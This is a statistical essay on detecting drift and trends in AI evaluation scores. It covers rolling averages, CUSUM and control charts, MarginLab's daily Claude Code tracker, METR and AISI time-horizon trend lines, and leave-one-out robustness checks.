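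Independent daily scores cross their long-run mean every two days on average. If the noise is normally distributed, a 7-day rolling average crosses it about every 6 days and a 30-day average about every 12. A developer with an unchanged model should therefore expect its 30-day average to stay above the mean for a week or two, then below it for a week or two, and to keep alternating this way.

Pollock disputes the common claim that filters create false cycles, and argues that the filters econometricians now use cannot do so. He has a point even about simple averages, because they add no new fluctuation to the data. Random scores already contain both slow and fast movements, and averaging removes mainly the fast ones. But this makes little difference to somebody reading a dashboard, because the slow waves that remain are still due to chance.

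Rolling averages can lead testers to count the same evidence several times. If the weekly average is below the baseline for five days in a row, those five averages draw on only 11 daily scores, and three of the scores appear in all five. Testers should run significance tests on the daily results, or on weeks that don't overlap, and use the rolling average only to show the trend on a chart.

### Pooled counts and exponential weights

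A rolling average of daily rates gives each day the same weight, even if some days have far fewer results. Suppose a tester runs 50 prompts a day and gets 45 safe responses on each of six days. On the seventh day the service is unreliable and only 10 prompts finish, six of them with safe responses. The average of the seven daily rates is 85.7%. The pooled rate, which is total safe responses divided by total responses, is 276/310, or 89.0%.

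The pooled rate is usually better because it weights every response equally, and a tester can compute an ordinary confidence interval from the two counts. When each day has the same number of responses, the two methods give the same result. Neither shows whether the 40 missing prompts would have produced bad responses, so a published average needs to include the daily counts.

Exponential weighting avoids the false recovery on day 15. The tester updates the average with a fixed fraction λ of each new result:

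Eₜ = λxₜ + (1 − λ)Eₜ₋₁

Older results count less in the weighted average, but they never drop out of it. Setting λ = 2/(k + 1) gives the same standard error and average data age as a k-day rolling average, so λ is 0.25 for 7 days. In the one-day dip example, the weighted average falls to 86.5% on day 8, climbs to 87.4% on day 9 and reaches 89.4% by day 14. It reacts faster than the rolling average and does not jump a week after the bad day.

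The exponentially weighted average still climbs for days after the model has fully recovered, and after a lasting fall it never quite reaches the new level. By day 14 it would be at 77.9%, while the rolling average would already have reached 76%. It is also harder to explain because it isn't a simple count of violations out of a number of prompts. The pooled count is the better choice for a public report, but exponential weights are slightly better for an internal alarm.

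### Averaging across models and checkpoints

All of these averages assume that the tester is measuring the same thing each time, but each release is a different model. Suppose five successive releases have true violation rates of 2.0%, 2.1%, 1.9%, 5.0% and 2.0%, and the developer publishes the average of the latest three. The published rate for the fourth release is 3.0%, well below the 5.0% its users experience. The fifth release fixes the problem, but its published rate is still 3.0%.

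People use a particular release, perhaps for months, and an average across releases doesn't describe any one of them. If a release's score is too noisy to publish by itself, testers should test that release on more prompts, or more times, rather than average in results from earlier releases. For the same reason, if a product's underlying model changes, testers should restart the averaging window at each known change.

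Checkpoints from late in one training run, by contrast, are nearly the same model, and much of the difference between their scores is noise from the last few steps of training. *Signal and Noise* (2025) tested whether averaging their scores helps developers make decisions. Developers often test a choice, such as which training data to use, on small models and hope that the option that does best will also do best at full size. Decision accuracy is the share of such comparisons in which the same option wins at both sizes.

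Averaging the scores of several checkpoints improved decision accuracy by 2.4% over 30 tasks, with gains on all but two. It also helped predict, from training runs stopped early, which model would be better at the end. When small models were used to predict a large model's exact score, averaging reduced the error on 20 of the 30 tasks. This last result is weaker evidence than it sounds, because 30 fair coin tosses give 20 or more heads about 5% of the time.

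The gains are modest, which makes sense because averaging checkpoints removes only one of several sources of noise, as *Signal and Noise* points out. But averaging adds little work if the developer has saved the checkpoints anyway. It also helped in Wang's comparison of two training runs, where the z-score doubled after he averaged five checkpoints.

Both results concern choices between training methods, but a developer releases only one checkpoint, and a safety table should give that checkpoint's score. An average across checkpoints would be especially misleading if the last stage of training was meant to change the model's refusals, because the earlier checkpoints would then behave differently from the released one.

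### MarginLab's daily tracker

MarginLab, which is independent of the large AI developers, publishes a daily test of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The test measures coding ability, but the same statistics would apply to a safety test. According to *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift*, MarginLab runs 50 tasks a day from SWE-Bench-Pro, a benchmark of software engineering problems, and combines the results into weekly and monthly pass rates. It uses the ordinary Claude Code program without a custom harness so that the score reflects what customers get.

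In late January 2026, MarginLab reported that Claude Opus 4.5's pass rate on its tracker had fallen from a baseline of 58% to 54% over 655 evaluations. It called the drop (4.1 points before rounding) statistically significant. The claim started a long argument on the forum Hacker News, and a copy of the discussion is on the site frontpage.

MarginLab's threshold was ±3.8 points, which is what the standard formula gives for 655 independent results at a pass rate of 58%: 1.96 × √(0.58 × 0.42/655) = 3.8. The 4.1-point fall just exceeds it, with a p-value of 0.03.

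But this calculation treats the 58% baseline as exact. One commenter correctly objected that MarginLab considered the uncertainty in only one of the two measurements. The baseline also came from a finite number of runs, so the tester needs the standard error of the difference. If the baseline came from 655 runs too, the threshold rises to ±5.4 points and the fall is no longer significant.

| Runs behind the baseline | Threshold (points) | p-value for a 4.1-point fall |
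|---|---|---|
| Treated as exact | ±3.8 | 0.03 |
| 2,000 | ±4.4 | 0.07 |
| 655 | ±5.4 | 0.13 |
| 350 | ±6.4 | 0.21 |

The baseline would need roughly 4,200 runs for the fall to be significant, or 84 days of testing at MarginLab's pace. A commenter noted that the chart began only on 8 January and asked whether that was an unusually good day. The question is fair, because if a baseline is high by chance, every later period will look like a decline.

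The sample is also oddly small for a monthly figure, since 655 evaluations at 50 tasks a day amount to about 13 days of testing.

MarginLab seems to have kept the same method for Opus 4.6. *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift* lists thresholds of ±13.8 points for 50 tasks, ±4.8 for 350 and ±2.3 for 1,400. The daily threshold of ±13.8 again matches the formula for a pass rate near 50% and a baseline treated as exact. The same method would give ±5.2 for 350 tasks and ±2.6 for 1,400 (13.8 divided by √7 and √28), but the listed thresholds are smaller, and the article doesn't explain why.

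Claude Code did have a real problem in January. An engineer on its team replied in the discussion that Anthropic had introduced a fault in the harness on 26 January and rolled it back on the 28th. But the fault probably can't account for the whole fall. If it affected three daily runs, or 150 of the 655 evaluations, it would have had to cut the pass rate on those days by 18 points to lower the overall rate by 4.1 points, and a drop that large would have stood out in the daily scores.

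The most useful suggestion in the discussion was to run the same tasks on a control, an openly available model that the tester hosts and never changes. If both models' scores fall, the cause is probably in the test. MarginLab would have to pay for the extra runs, and subtracting one noisy score from another adds noise, but statistics on the deployed model's scores alone can't show whether the model got worse or the test broke.

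### The same tasks every day

The thresholds in the table also assume that each of the 655 results comes from a different task. If MarginLab runs the same 50 tasks every day, the 655 results are about 13 attempts at each task. The correct threshold then depends on what the tester wants to claim.

The thresholds are too wide for a claim about these 50 tasks, because the differences between tasks cancel and only rerun noise remains. If half of the variance comes from differences between tasks and half from reruns, the threshold with 655 runs in each period is 1.96 × √(2 × 0.5 × 0.58 × 0.42/655), or ±3.8 points. This happens to equal the threshold MarginLab used, and the fall would then be significant.

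The threshold is ±2.7 points if only a quarter of the variance comes from reruns, and ±5.4 again if the tasks are all equally hard. An outsider can't tell which figure applies without each task's pass rate in each period, which MarginLab could publish.

A claim about coding in general needs more caution, because a fault may hurt some kinds of task more than others. Suppose the true change varies from task to task with a standard deviation of 15 points. Averaging over 50 tasks leaves a standard error of 15/√50, or 2.1 points, and running the same tasks for another month wouldn't reduce it. Adding the rerun noise from the half-and-half case brings the threshold to ±5.6 points. The same data could therefore be strong evidence that Claude Code got worse on these 50 tasks without making it clear whether it got worse at programming in general.

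Results from the same day may also be correlated. All 50 tasks share that day's server load and version of Claude Code, so a problem with either can lower many results at once. If this happens often, daily scores will vary more than any formula that assumes independent tasks predicts. The safest check is to measure the day-to-day variation directly, as control charts do.

### What 50 tasks a day can catch

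MarginLab's tasks belong to the SWE-bench family of benchmarks. In the discussion on frontpage, a SWE-bench author attributed much of the movement in MarginLab's results to the small daily sample and to random causes such as overloaded servers. He wrote that he would use 300 tasks and run them five or ten times a day, which is 30 to 60 times as many runs as MarginLab's 50 daily tasks. MarginLab has put the cost of those 50 tasks at $100 to $150 a day at Anthropic's usage prices, so his version would cost $3,000 to $9,000 a day.

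Other commenters answered that slow or overloaded servers are part of what customers experience, so a tracker should count them. One sensibly suggested that the test should count worse answers as failures if an overloaded service gives them without telling anyone, but should wait and try again after an error, as a real user would. Testers have to choose a rule before the results arrive.

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three later faults that show how much a small tracker can miss. One was an instruction to keep answers short, which Anthropic added on 16 April 2026 after several weeks of internal tests had found no regression. A broader set of evaluations later found a 3% drop on one test for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April, four days after adding it. If 3% means 3 percentage points, a tracker with 50 tasks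 a day and an exactly known baseline would need about six weeks to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop.

Anthropic also released Opus 4.7 on the day it added the instruction. A tracker that switched to the new model that day would have mixed the effects of the two changes. Anthropic could separate them because it tested both models with and without the instruction.

From 26 March to 10 April, a bug made Claude Code discard its earlier reasoning on every turn, but only in sessions that had been idle for over an hour. A benchmark that works through each task without a break would never have triggered this bug, so adding more tasks would not have helped detect it.

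The remaining change affected far more people. On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning from high to medium, then reversed the decision on 7 April after complaints. The change lasted five weeks, so a tracker that used the default settings could have caught it if the loss in quality was large enough, though Anthropic's own tests had found the loss to be slight.

Anthropic writes that at first the complaints were hard to tell from normal variation in user feedback and its internal evaluations did not reproduce the problems. Users' reports eventually led it to the causes. A daily benchmark is therefore a useful addition to complaints and usage data, but steady scores are weak evidence that nothing has gone wrong.

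### Looking every day

A daily tracker is also more likely to raise a false alarm than a single comparison between two releases. If a tester runs an independent test at the 5% level every day for 30 days, and the model never changes, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 79%. False alarms will occur once every 20 days on average.

Weekly averages don't solve the problem of repeated checks. If a tester recomputes a 7-day average every morning and tests it at the 5% level, the overlap between windows keeps the monthly chance of a false alarm below the 79% expected from 30 independent daily tests. But four separate weeks alone give a 19% chance, and the overlapping windows add to it. MarginLab reports a significant change on any of its daily, weekly and monthly figures, which further raises the chance of a false alarm.

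For a fixed month of daily checks, testers can divide the significance threshold by the number of checks, as they do when testing many categories. With 30 checks, each needs a p-value below 0.0017, and the difference needed for significance on any one day rises from about 14 points to 22. But a tracker has no end date, so the total number of checks isn't fixed. If testers start a new correction each month, they allow a 5% chance of a false alarm every month. If they correct for ten years of checks from the start, they will detect almost nothing in the first year.

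The more natural measures of a monitoring rule are how long it runs, on average, before raising a false alarm and how long it takes to detect a real change of a given size. Factories have used such rules for decades to spot machines drifting out of adjustment.

### Control charts and CUSUM

A control chart is a plot of the daily scores with a line at the baseline mean and a limit on each side. For single daily scores, the limits are

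mean ± 2.66 × average moving range

The moving range is the absolute difference between one day's score and the next. For independent scores that follow a bell curve, it averages 1.128 standard deviations, so limits set at 2.66 times the average moving range are three standard deviations from the mean (2.66 × 1.128 ≈ 3). About one score in 370 will fall outside them by chance.

Suppose the first ten pass rates are 58, 62, 52, 60, 56, 64, 54, 58, 50 and 60. Their mean is 57.4. The nine moving ranges (4, 10, 8, 4, 8, 10, 4, 8 and 10) average 7.3, so the limits are 57.4 ± 19.5, or about 38 to 77. The calculation uses the actual scatter between days, so it accounts for repeated tasks and daily changes in server load without assumptions about either. If the model shifts partway through the baseline period, the shift inflates only one moving range, so it widens these limits much less than it would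 widen limits based on an ordinary standard deviation.

Rolling averages are unsuitable for this kind of chart because neighbouring averages are so similar that their moving ranges are tiny, which makes the limits far too narrow. If the daily results were pure noise, about a quarter of their 7-day averages would fall outside the limits.

The chart is also poorly suited to rare violations. If a model breaks the policy a few times a month, most daily scores are zero and the lower limit is negative. Plotting the number of prompts between violations works better.

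Control charts are good at spotting a collapse, but each day's verdict ignores the days before it, so they are slow to notice a small, lasting fall. CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, adds up the evidence. To watch for a fall, the tester updates a running total every day:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + (baseline − xₜ) − a)

The total grows when a score is more than *a* points below the baseline and shrinks otherwise, but never goes below zero. The tester raises an alarm when the total passes a limit *h*. The value of *a* is usually half the fall that the tester most wants to catch.

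In this example, the baseline is 58, daily noise is 7 points, the target fall is 7 points (so a is 3.5), and h is 33. If the next seven scores are 50, 56, 48, 44, 52, 46 and 50, the running total is 4.5, 3.0, 9.5, 20.0, 22.5, 31.0 and 35.5. It passes h on the seventh day, which triggers the alarm. With the same noise, a control chart has its lower limit at 37, well below the lowest of the seven scores, 44.

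The next table shows the average number of days until each rule raises an alarm, with daily noise of 7 points, about what the coin formula gives for 50 tasks. The CUSUM uses a second running total to detect rises as well as falls.

| Rule | No change | Fall of 3.5 points | Fall of 7 points | Fall of 14 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daily test at 5% | 20 | 13 | 6 | 2 |
| Control chart | 370 | 155 | 44 | 6 |
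| CUSUM | 370 | 35 | 10 | 4 |

The daily test is fastest, but it gives a false alarm every three weeks, so a tester would have little reason to believe any particular alarm. CUSUM gives false alarms as rarely as the control chart and detects a 7-point fall in less than a quarter of the time. The control chart is a little faster at detecting a sudden 28-point fall, taking 1.2 days on average against about 2 for CUSUM. Many testers run both, though the two together produce more false alarms than either alone.

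A safety team may prefer a lower h to detect changes sooner, at the risk of more false alarms. This is reasonable if an alarm leads to an extra test run rather than withdrawal of the model.

These averages depend on an accurate baseline, and CUSUM is especially sensitive because it adds up the same baseline error every day. If daily scores have a standard deviation of 7 points, the mean of a 13-day baseline has a standard error of 1.9 points. If the baseline were 2 points too high by chance, false alarms would come about every 100 days instead of every 370. A tester can avoid most of this problem by collecting more data for the baseline than for any later period.

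### Intervals for repeated looks

Neither chart gives a range for how much the model has changed. An ordinary 95% confidence interval does, but its guarantee holds only if the tester checks once, at a time chosen beforehand. A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one for each day, and in at least 95% of uses every interval in the series contains the true value. This guarantee holds even if the tester looks every morning, publishes whenever the result seems interesting and stops at any time, so statisticians call such intervals always valid.

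One standard version, for the mean of n daily scores with known noise σ, is

mean ± (σ/n) × √((n + c) × ln((n + c)/(0.0025c)))

The constant c determines when the intervals are tightest, and 0.0025 is the square of the 5% error rate. With 7 points of daily noise and c = 4, the two kinds of interval compare as follows, in points.

| Days of data | Ordinary 95% interval | Confidence sequence |
|---|---|---|
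| 7 | ±5.2 | ±8.8 |
| 30 | ±2.5 | ±3.9 |
| 90 | ±1.4 | ±2.3 |

A confidence interval that stays valid no matter how often people check the results is 55% to 70% wider than an ordinary one. At 30 days, the tester would need more than twice as much data to match the ordinary interval's width. The extra width is worth accepting for a public tracker, because its readers check it whenever they like and tend to share the most alarming days.

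A confidence sequence for the mean since launch is a poor fault detector, though. Suppose a model runs at its baseline for 60 days and then falls by 7 points. The 60 good days dilute the fall, so the average typically takes about 30 days to leave the baseline's range, while CUSUM would need about 10 days to detect the fall. The sequence is better for comparing a new release, from its first day, with a well-measured baseline, and CUSUM is better for detecting a fault that could begin on any day.

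Under any alarm rule, the scores that trigger an alarm exaggerate how far the model's score has fallen. On the control chart, a score has to be 21 points below the baseline to trigger an alarm, so if the true fall is 7 points, the measured fall will be at least three times as large. A tester who wants to publish the size of the fall should rerun the benchmark that day with more attempts and report the new result.

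## Trend lines across successive models

A deployed model can supply a new score every day, but each release usually adds only one score to the published record. To summarize a series of releases, an analyst plots each score against the model's release date and fits a straight line by least squares, which minimizes the squared vertical distances between the points and the line. For n models with release dates tᵢ and scores yᵢ, the slope and its standard error are

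b = Σ(tᵢ − t̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / Σ(tᵢ − t̄)²

SE(b) = s / √Σ(tᵢ − t̄)², where s² = Σ(distance from the line)² / (n − 2)

Suppose five releases, six months apart, have violation rates of 5.0%, 3.6%, 4.4%, 2.6% and 2.9%. The fitted line falls by 1.04 percentage points a year, with a standard error of 0.42. Fitting a level and a slope to five points leaves only three degrees of freedom, so the slope must be at least 3.18 standard errors from zero to be significant at the 5% level. It is 2.5 standard errors from zero, enough to pass the usual threshold of 1.96 but not this one. The 95% interval runs from a fall of 2.4 points a year to a rise of 0.3.

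### Two layers of error

Scores fall above or below the trend line partly because of measurement error. Each model's true rate also differs from the trend, because developers change the training data and methods between releases.

In the example, the typical distance from the line (s) is 0.67 points. If each model answered 5,000 prompts, measurement error alone would produce a typical distance of about 0.27 points. Subtracting the squares and taking the square root leaves 0.61 points of real scatter between models, although five models give only a rough estimate of it. Testing every model on unlimited prompts would reduce the slope's standard error only from 0.42 to 0.39, so a much more precise slope requires more releases.

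An analyst who ran a regression on all 25,000 individual responses would treat each one as separate evidence about the trend and get a standard error of about 0.17 points a year, less than half the correct figure.

Even a regression on the five scores can understate the uncertainty in the trend. Suppose the releases came in months 0, 20, 21, 23 and 24. With the same s, the formula gives a standard error 5% smaller than for evenly spaced releases, yet the slope depends almost entirely on the gap between the first model's score and the average of the other four. If the first score were 2 points higher, the fitted line at that date would rise by 1.96 points. Because the line always passes close to the isolated model's score, the distance between them cannot show whether that model was unusual. Refitting the line without each model in turn is a simple check on how much the trend depends on any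 one of them.

Related models can make the interval that software reports too narrow. If ten releases are really five pairs, each built on one base model, both members of a pair will tend to fall on the same side of the line. In the extreme case where they deviate from the line by the same amount, the fit has five independent points and the correct interval is more than twice as wide as the reported one.

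### Log and logit scales

A straight line through percentages eventually reaches impossible values. The example's line would fall below zero less than three years after the last release. Analysts avoid this by fitting the line to the logit of the rate:

logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

The ratio p/(1 − p) is the odds, so equal steps on the logit scale multiply the odds by the same factor. Halving the odds lowers a violation rate of 50% to 33%, and a rate of 2% to about 1%. Near zero, the logit is almost the same as the logarithm of the rate. For a score near 100%, such as the share of safe responses, it is almost the same as minus the logarithm of the failure rate.

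The disadvantage of the logit scale is that estimates are very noisy when violations are rare. The standard error is about one divided by the square root of the number of violations, or 0.32 for ten violations and 0.58 for three. A model with no violations has no finite logit. The usual solution is to fit the violation counts directly with a logistic regression that includes a separate random deviation for each model, which accounts for both the sampling error in each count and the variation of models around the trend.

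### METR's time horizon

The best-known trend line in AI evaluation comes from METR, a non-profit that tests models for dangerous capabilities. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. Longer horizons are worse for safety because a model that can finish long projects alone could also carry out long harmful ones.

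Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software, and used timed human attempts or estimates to set each task's length. They ran each model about eight times per task and fitted a curve to its success rate:

logit(p) = β × (log h − log t)

Here t is the human time for the task, h is the model's 50% time horizon and β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. They then fitted a straight line to log h against release date, which implies a constant doubling time. The estimated doubling time for 2019 to 2025 was 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240.

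That interval leaves out variation across models, because Kwa and colleagues computed it by repeatedly resampling the tasks and runs while keeping the same models. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), an economics paper that refits METR's data, states that its bands reflect variation across models but not uncertainty about the tasks. A complete interval would require resampling both models and tasks.

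The slope is still much more certain than any single horizon. In a January note on the method's limits, METR (2026) puts the error on one model's horizon at about a factor of two in each direction, and more for recent models. But if the tasks are easy, every model's horizon is too long by a similar factor, which raises the whole line without changing its slope. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis by the blogger ErnestScribbler (2026), found that allowing for errors in the human times could move individual horizons by a factor of 2.3 but changed the doubling time by less than 10% in every variation.

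Errors that grow or shrink with task length change the slope of the trend line. When Kwa and colleagues applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, they got a doubling time of around 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on their own tasks. They think the SWE-bench annotators underestimated how long the easiest tasks take, which made the early models' horizons too short and the growth too steep. METR's own suite has a similar weakness among its longest tasks, because only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more have human timings.

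The log scale also treats every tenfold increase as equal progress. Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) found that difficulty for AI models hardly changes between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Models moved through the easier range mainly in 2023 and 2024, so some of the rapid growth in those years reflects the scale. The continued growth since then is more impressive for the same reason.

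### The choice of start date

In January 2026, METR (2026) released Time Horizon 1.1, an enlarged suite of 228 tasks, and reported doubling times for three start dates. These doubling times predate a March correction that lowered recent horizons by up to 20%. The yearly growth factor is 2^(365/d), where d is the doubling time in days.

| Models released since | Doubling time, new suite (days) | Growth per year | Doubling time, old suite (days) | Growth per year |
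|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196.5 | 3.6 times | 195.8 | 3.6 times |
| 2023 | 130.8 | 7 times | 165.3 | 4.6 times |
| 2024 | 88.6 | 17 times | 108.9 | 10 times |

The choice of start date shifts the forecast by more than a year. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had an estimated horizon of 320 minutes. Reaching 167 hours, a month of human work, takes about five more doublings. Counting from Opus 4.5, models would reach that horizon in mid-2028 at the first rate, September 2027 at the second and February 2027 at the third.

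Each line assumes that growth was constant over its period. If progress accelerated, the 2019 line averages slow years with fast ones and understates the current pace. If the recent models did unusually well by chance, the 2024 line overstates the current pace. The three figures are not independent, because all of them include the models from 2024 onwards. For the 2023 line on the new suite, METR gives an interval of 107 to 161 days for the doubling time, which is growth of roughly 5 to 11 times a year. It gives no interval for the 2024 line.

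An analyst who looks at the chart before choosing a start date makes the problem worse, because some starting point will nearly always produce a steep line by chance. In 2025, Kwa and colleagues had only seven frontier models from 2024 and 2025, and wrote that it was unclear whether the apparent acceleration was noise. They recommended a change-point test, which checks whether the slope changed and accounts for having searched for the date of the change. Progress has stayed fast in later models, so the acceleration now looks more likely to be real, though its size depends on the task suite.

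The size of a reported change also depends on the unit. METR describes the drop in the 2023 doubling time from 165 to 131 days as about 20% faster progress. The doubling time fell by 21%, but the number of doublings per year rose by 26% and the yearly growth factor by 50%. A report should give both the doubling time and the growth factor, with an interval for each.

### AISI's revised cyber trend

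AISI also fits a trend to time horizons, using cyberattack tasks and an 80% success rate. In November 2025 it estimated that these horizons doubled every eight months (a factor of 2.8 a year), and the UK government used that figure when it announced AISI's first trends report. By February 2026 AISI had revised its estimate to 4.7 months (a factor of 5.9 a year). The February fit starts in late 2024, but AISI does not give the start date of the November fit, so a different window may explain part of the revision.

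AISI refitted the February trend, leaving out one model at a time, and got doubling times between 4.1 and 5.0 months. This is good evidence that the result does not depend on any single model. But the full uncertainty is much wider than this range, because every refit used the same tasks and none could include future models. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 later performed well above both trends.

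In May, AISI wrote that it was too early to tell whether these two results marked a new pace. AISI was right, because two high scores fit a one-time jump as well as a steeper slope, and only results from later models can distinguish the two. The suite also had only six tasks of eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time, so the tests could put almost no upper limit on its time horizon. AISI notes that METR's data give a similar doubling time of 4.2 months since late 2024. This agreement makes it less likely that AISI's result is a quirk of its tasks, but the two series cover largely the same models and so share most of the model-to-model scatter.

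METR later faced the same choice between a jump and a steeper slope when it examined Anthropic's internal data. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR's November 2026 estimate that scores on a capability index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (interval 1.5 to 2.8). In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi writes that the public models' scores alone could fit a single jump at Mythos, but the unreleased models' scores rule that out. Outsiders therefore cannot fully check the conclusion from public scores.

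### Charts that show only records

Many trend lines include only models that set a record when they came out. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) forecasts capabilities from such models, AISI fits its trend to the most capable model at each date, and Poleg, in *The Task Horizon*, charts the running maximum of METR's horizons. This is a reasonable way to follow the frontier, but record scores overestimate true performance on average, as does the score of a checkpoint chosen for scoring highest.

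Suppose ten successive models all have a true violation rate of 3%, and a developer tests each on 1,000 prompts. The lowest measured rate so far will average about 2.7% after two models, 2.4% after five and 2.2% after ten. A chart of these record lows would show the violation rate falling by more than a quarter, although no model was safer than the first.

A trend line through record scores becomes too steep when the number of competing models grows, because the best of many scores is inflated more by luck than the best of a few. If every record were inflated by the same amount, the slope would not change. The bias is small for METR's long-run trend, because time horizons grew more than 3,000-fold between GPT-2 and o3 and the noise is around twofold. Safety scores often change by less than their noise, and in those cases the bias can produce the entire trend.

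The uncertainty can also be large for an individual METR record. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that Claude Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon was twice that of the previous leader, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. In a March note, METR (2026) found that excluding the publicly available tasks reduced the estimate to 7 hours 11 minutes, mostly because the model had done extremely well on a few research-engineering tasks. METR suspects this shows how much a few tasks can affect the estimate, and found no evidence that the model had memorized them.

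Leaving out the highest scores creates the opposite bias. METR's public tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, marks measurements above 16 hours as unreliable, and *The Customer Is the Builder* drops models above that limit. Near the limit, this removes models that scored high by chance and keeps those that scored low by chance, which flattens the line. The better method is to keep such a model in the fit as "at least 16 hours". The problem is likely to grow. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

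A chart that plots only record scores can never show a regression on a safety benchmark, so developers should plot every release and mark the records. They should also retest a record-setting model on fresh items before relying on its score.

### After an unusually good or bad release

An extreme score usually combines a real deviation with luck, and the next model is unlikely to repeat both. Its score will therefore tend to be closer to the trend, an effect called regression to the mean.

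The third release in the five-model example scored 4.4%, while the trend line was at 3.7%. Without any special effort, the next release would probably score about 3.2%, an improvement of 1.2 points. The trend accounts for only 0.5 points of that, and the rest is recovery from an unusually bad result. If the developer had introduced a new safety procedure after the third release, it could easily credit the procedure with the whole improvement. Closely related models may share a real weakness, in which case the recovery will be smaller.

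The same effect can distort a comparison of two growth rates. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR warned that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. If so, some of the 1.9-fold acceleration is a return to a normal pace.

### Two, four or ten models

A line fits any two models' results perfectly, so it gives no information about scatter. Pairs of models in METR's January table give doubling times of about 16 years (the first two versions of GPT-4), 50 days (Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3), and 188 days (GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5). A reader can test whether two models differ, but cannot conclude anything about a trend from them.

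With more models, a slope becomes significant at the 5% level once the line explains a large enough share of the variation in scores.

| Models | Multiplier for the 95% interval | Variation the line must explain |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12.7 | 99% |
| 4 | 4.3 | 90% |
| 5 | 3.2 | 77% |
| 10 | 2.3 | 40% |

Four models are enough to establish the direction of a trend only if their scores lie almost exactly on a line, and the rate of change usually remains very uncertain. Ten fairly independent models are often enough to establish the direction and a rough rate, but rarely enough to show that the rate has changed. If releases are evenly spaced and the possible break is in the middle, the standard error of the change in slope is four times that of a single slope fitted to all the models.

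Predicting the next model's violation rate is harder still, because that rate will itself deviate from the line. In the five-model example, the line predicts a rate of 2.1% for a release six months after the last one. The 95% prediction interval extends about 3 points above and below that, so a rate of 5% would not be evidence that the downward trend had ended.

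## Single runs and dropped results

Refitting a trend line without each model in turn shows how much the slope depends on any one of them. Testers can check any headline figure the same way, by recomputing it without each run, item, category or model in turn and reporting the lowest and highest results next to the original. Statisticians call this a leave-one-out analysis.

Suppose a developer reports that violations fell by an average of 0.6 percentage points across eight categories. The changes in the categories are -4.1, -0.6, -0.5, -0.2, -0.2, +0.1, +0.3 and +0.4 points. For an average of n results, leaving out result xᵢ moves the average by

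(x̄ − xᵢ)/(n − 1)

Removing the first category changes the average by (−0.6 + 4.1)/7, or 0.5 points, leaving a fall of only 0.1. Removing any other single category instead leaves a fall of between 0.60 and 0.74 points. The developer has made the model much safer in one category and left the rest about where they were, which a reader could not tell from the headline.

When we leave out one category at a time, the average change ranges from a fall of 0.74 points to a fall of 0.10. This leave-one-out range is not a confidence interval, so it doesn't rule out a rise. If we treat the eight categories as a sample of possible harms, the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 1.8 points to a rise of 0.6. The leave-one-out range is narrower because any two of its averages share six of their seven categories.

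Removing one prompt from a test of 1,000 changes the violation rate by at most about 0.1 percentage points, so the range of rates from removing prompts one at a time will nearly always look reassuring. If 30 of the prompts share a jailbreak template, the tester learns more by removing all 30 together.

*There Is No Neutral Harness* (Parupudi, 2026) gives an example from capability testing. Parupudi ran 12 openly available models on 3,679 multiple-choice questions from four benchmarks, using 26 reasonable versions of the harness. In the main version, the correct answer was the first option on every TruthfulQA question, so Parupudi recalculated every headline result without that benchmark.

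| Result | All four benchmarks | Without TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|
| Models that rank first under at least one version | 4 | 3 |
| Models that reach the top three under at least one version | 8 | 9 |
| Lowest rank correlation with the main version | -0.09 | +0.03 |

With the one benchmark known to be flawed left out, the choice of harness can still decide the winner, but the number of possible winners changes, as Parupudi acknowledges. The study also gives the margin behind every first place. Two of the four winners each came first under only one version of the harness, one by a single question and the other by three, so either result could easily have gone the other way. Leaving out each of the other three benchmarks as well would have been a fuller check, because a benchmark can determine a result without being faulty.

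### Finding the few results that matter most

Leaving out one result at a time may not reveal that a conclusion depends on several results together. Checking every small group of results is rarely practical. For example, there are more than a billion ways to remove four results from 400, so at one second per analysis the full check would take over 33 years.

Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2020), in *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*, offer a shortcut that they developed for economics:

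1. Give every result a weight of 1, and calculate how fast the headline figure would change if that weight changed slightly. This is the result's influence score.
2. Sort the results by influence, and select those whose removal would push the figure furthest towards the opposite conclusion.
3. Add up the scores until the predicted change is large enough to reverse the conclusion.
4. Delete the selected results and run the analysis once more.

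For a simple average, the influence score is (xᵢ − x̄)/n, so the method picks the most extreme results. It also works for regressions and many other analyses, where the analyst can use it to look for a group of results whose removal would change the sign of an effect or its statistical significance. The last step confirms any reversal. If the method finds no such group, one may still exist, because some results have a large effect only when removed together.

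In a study of small loans in Mexico, Broderick and colleagues found that one observation out of 16,500 determined whether the estimated average effect on household profit was positive or negative. Other results they checked held when they removed 5% or even 10% of the data.

An average can have a small standard error and still depend on a small share of the results. If 40,000 results follow a bell curve and average 0.03 standard deviations above zero, the average is six standard errors from zero, so chance is a very poor explanation. But removing the highest 1.1% of the results would bring the average down to zero. More data would shrink the standard error but leave that share at about 1.1%, because the share depends on the size of the effect compared with the spread of individual results.

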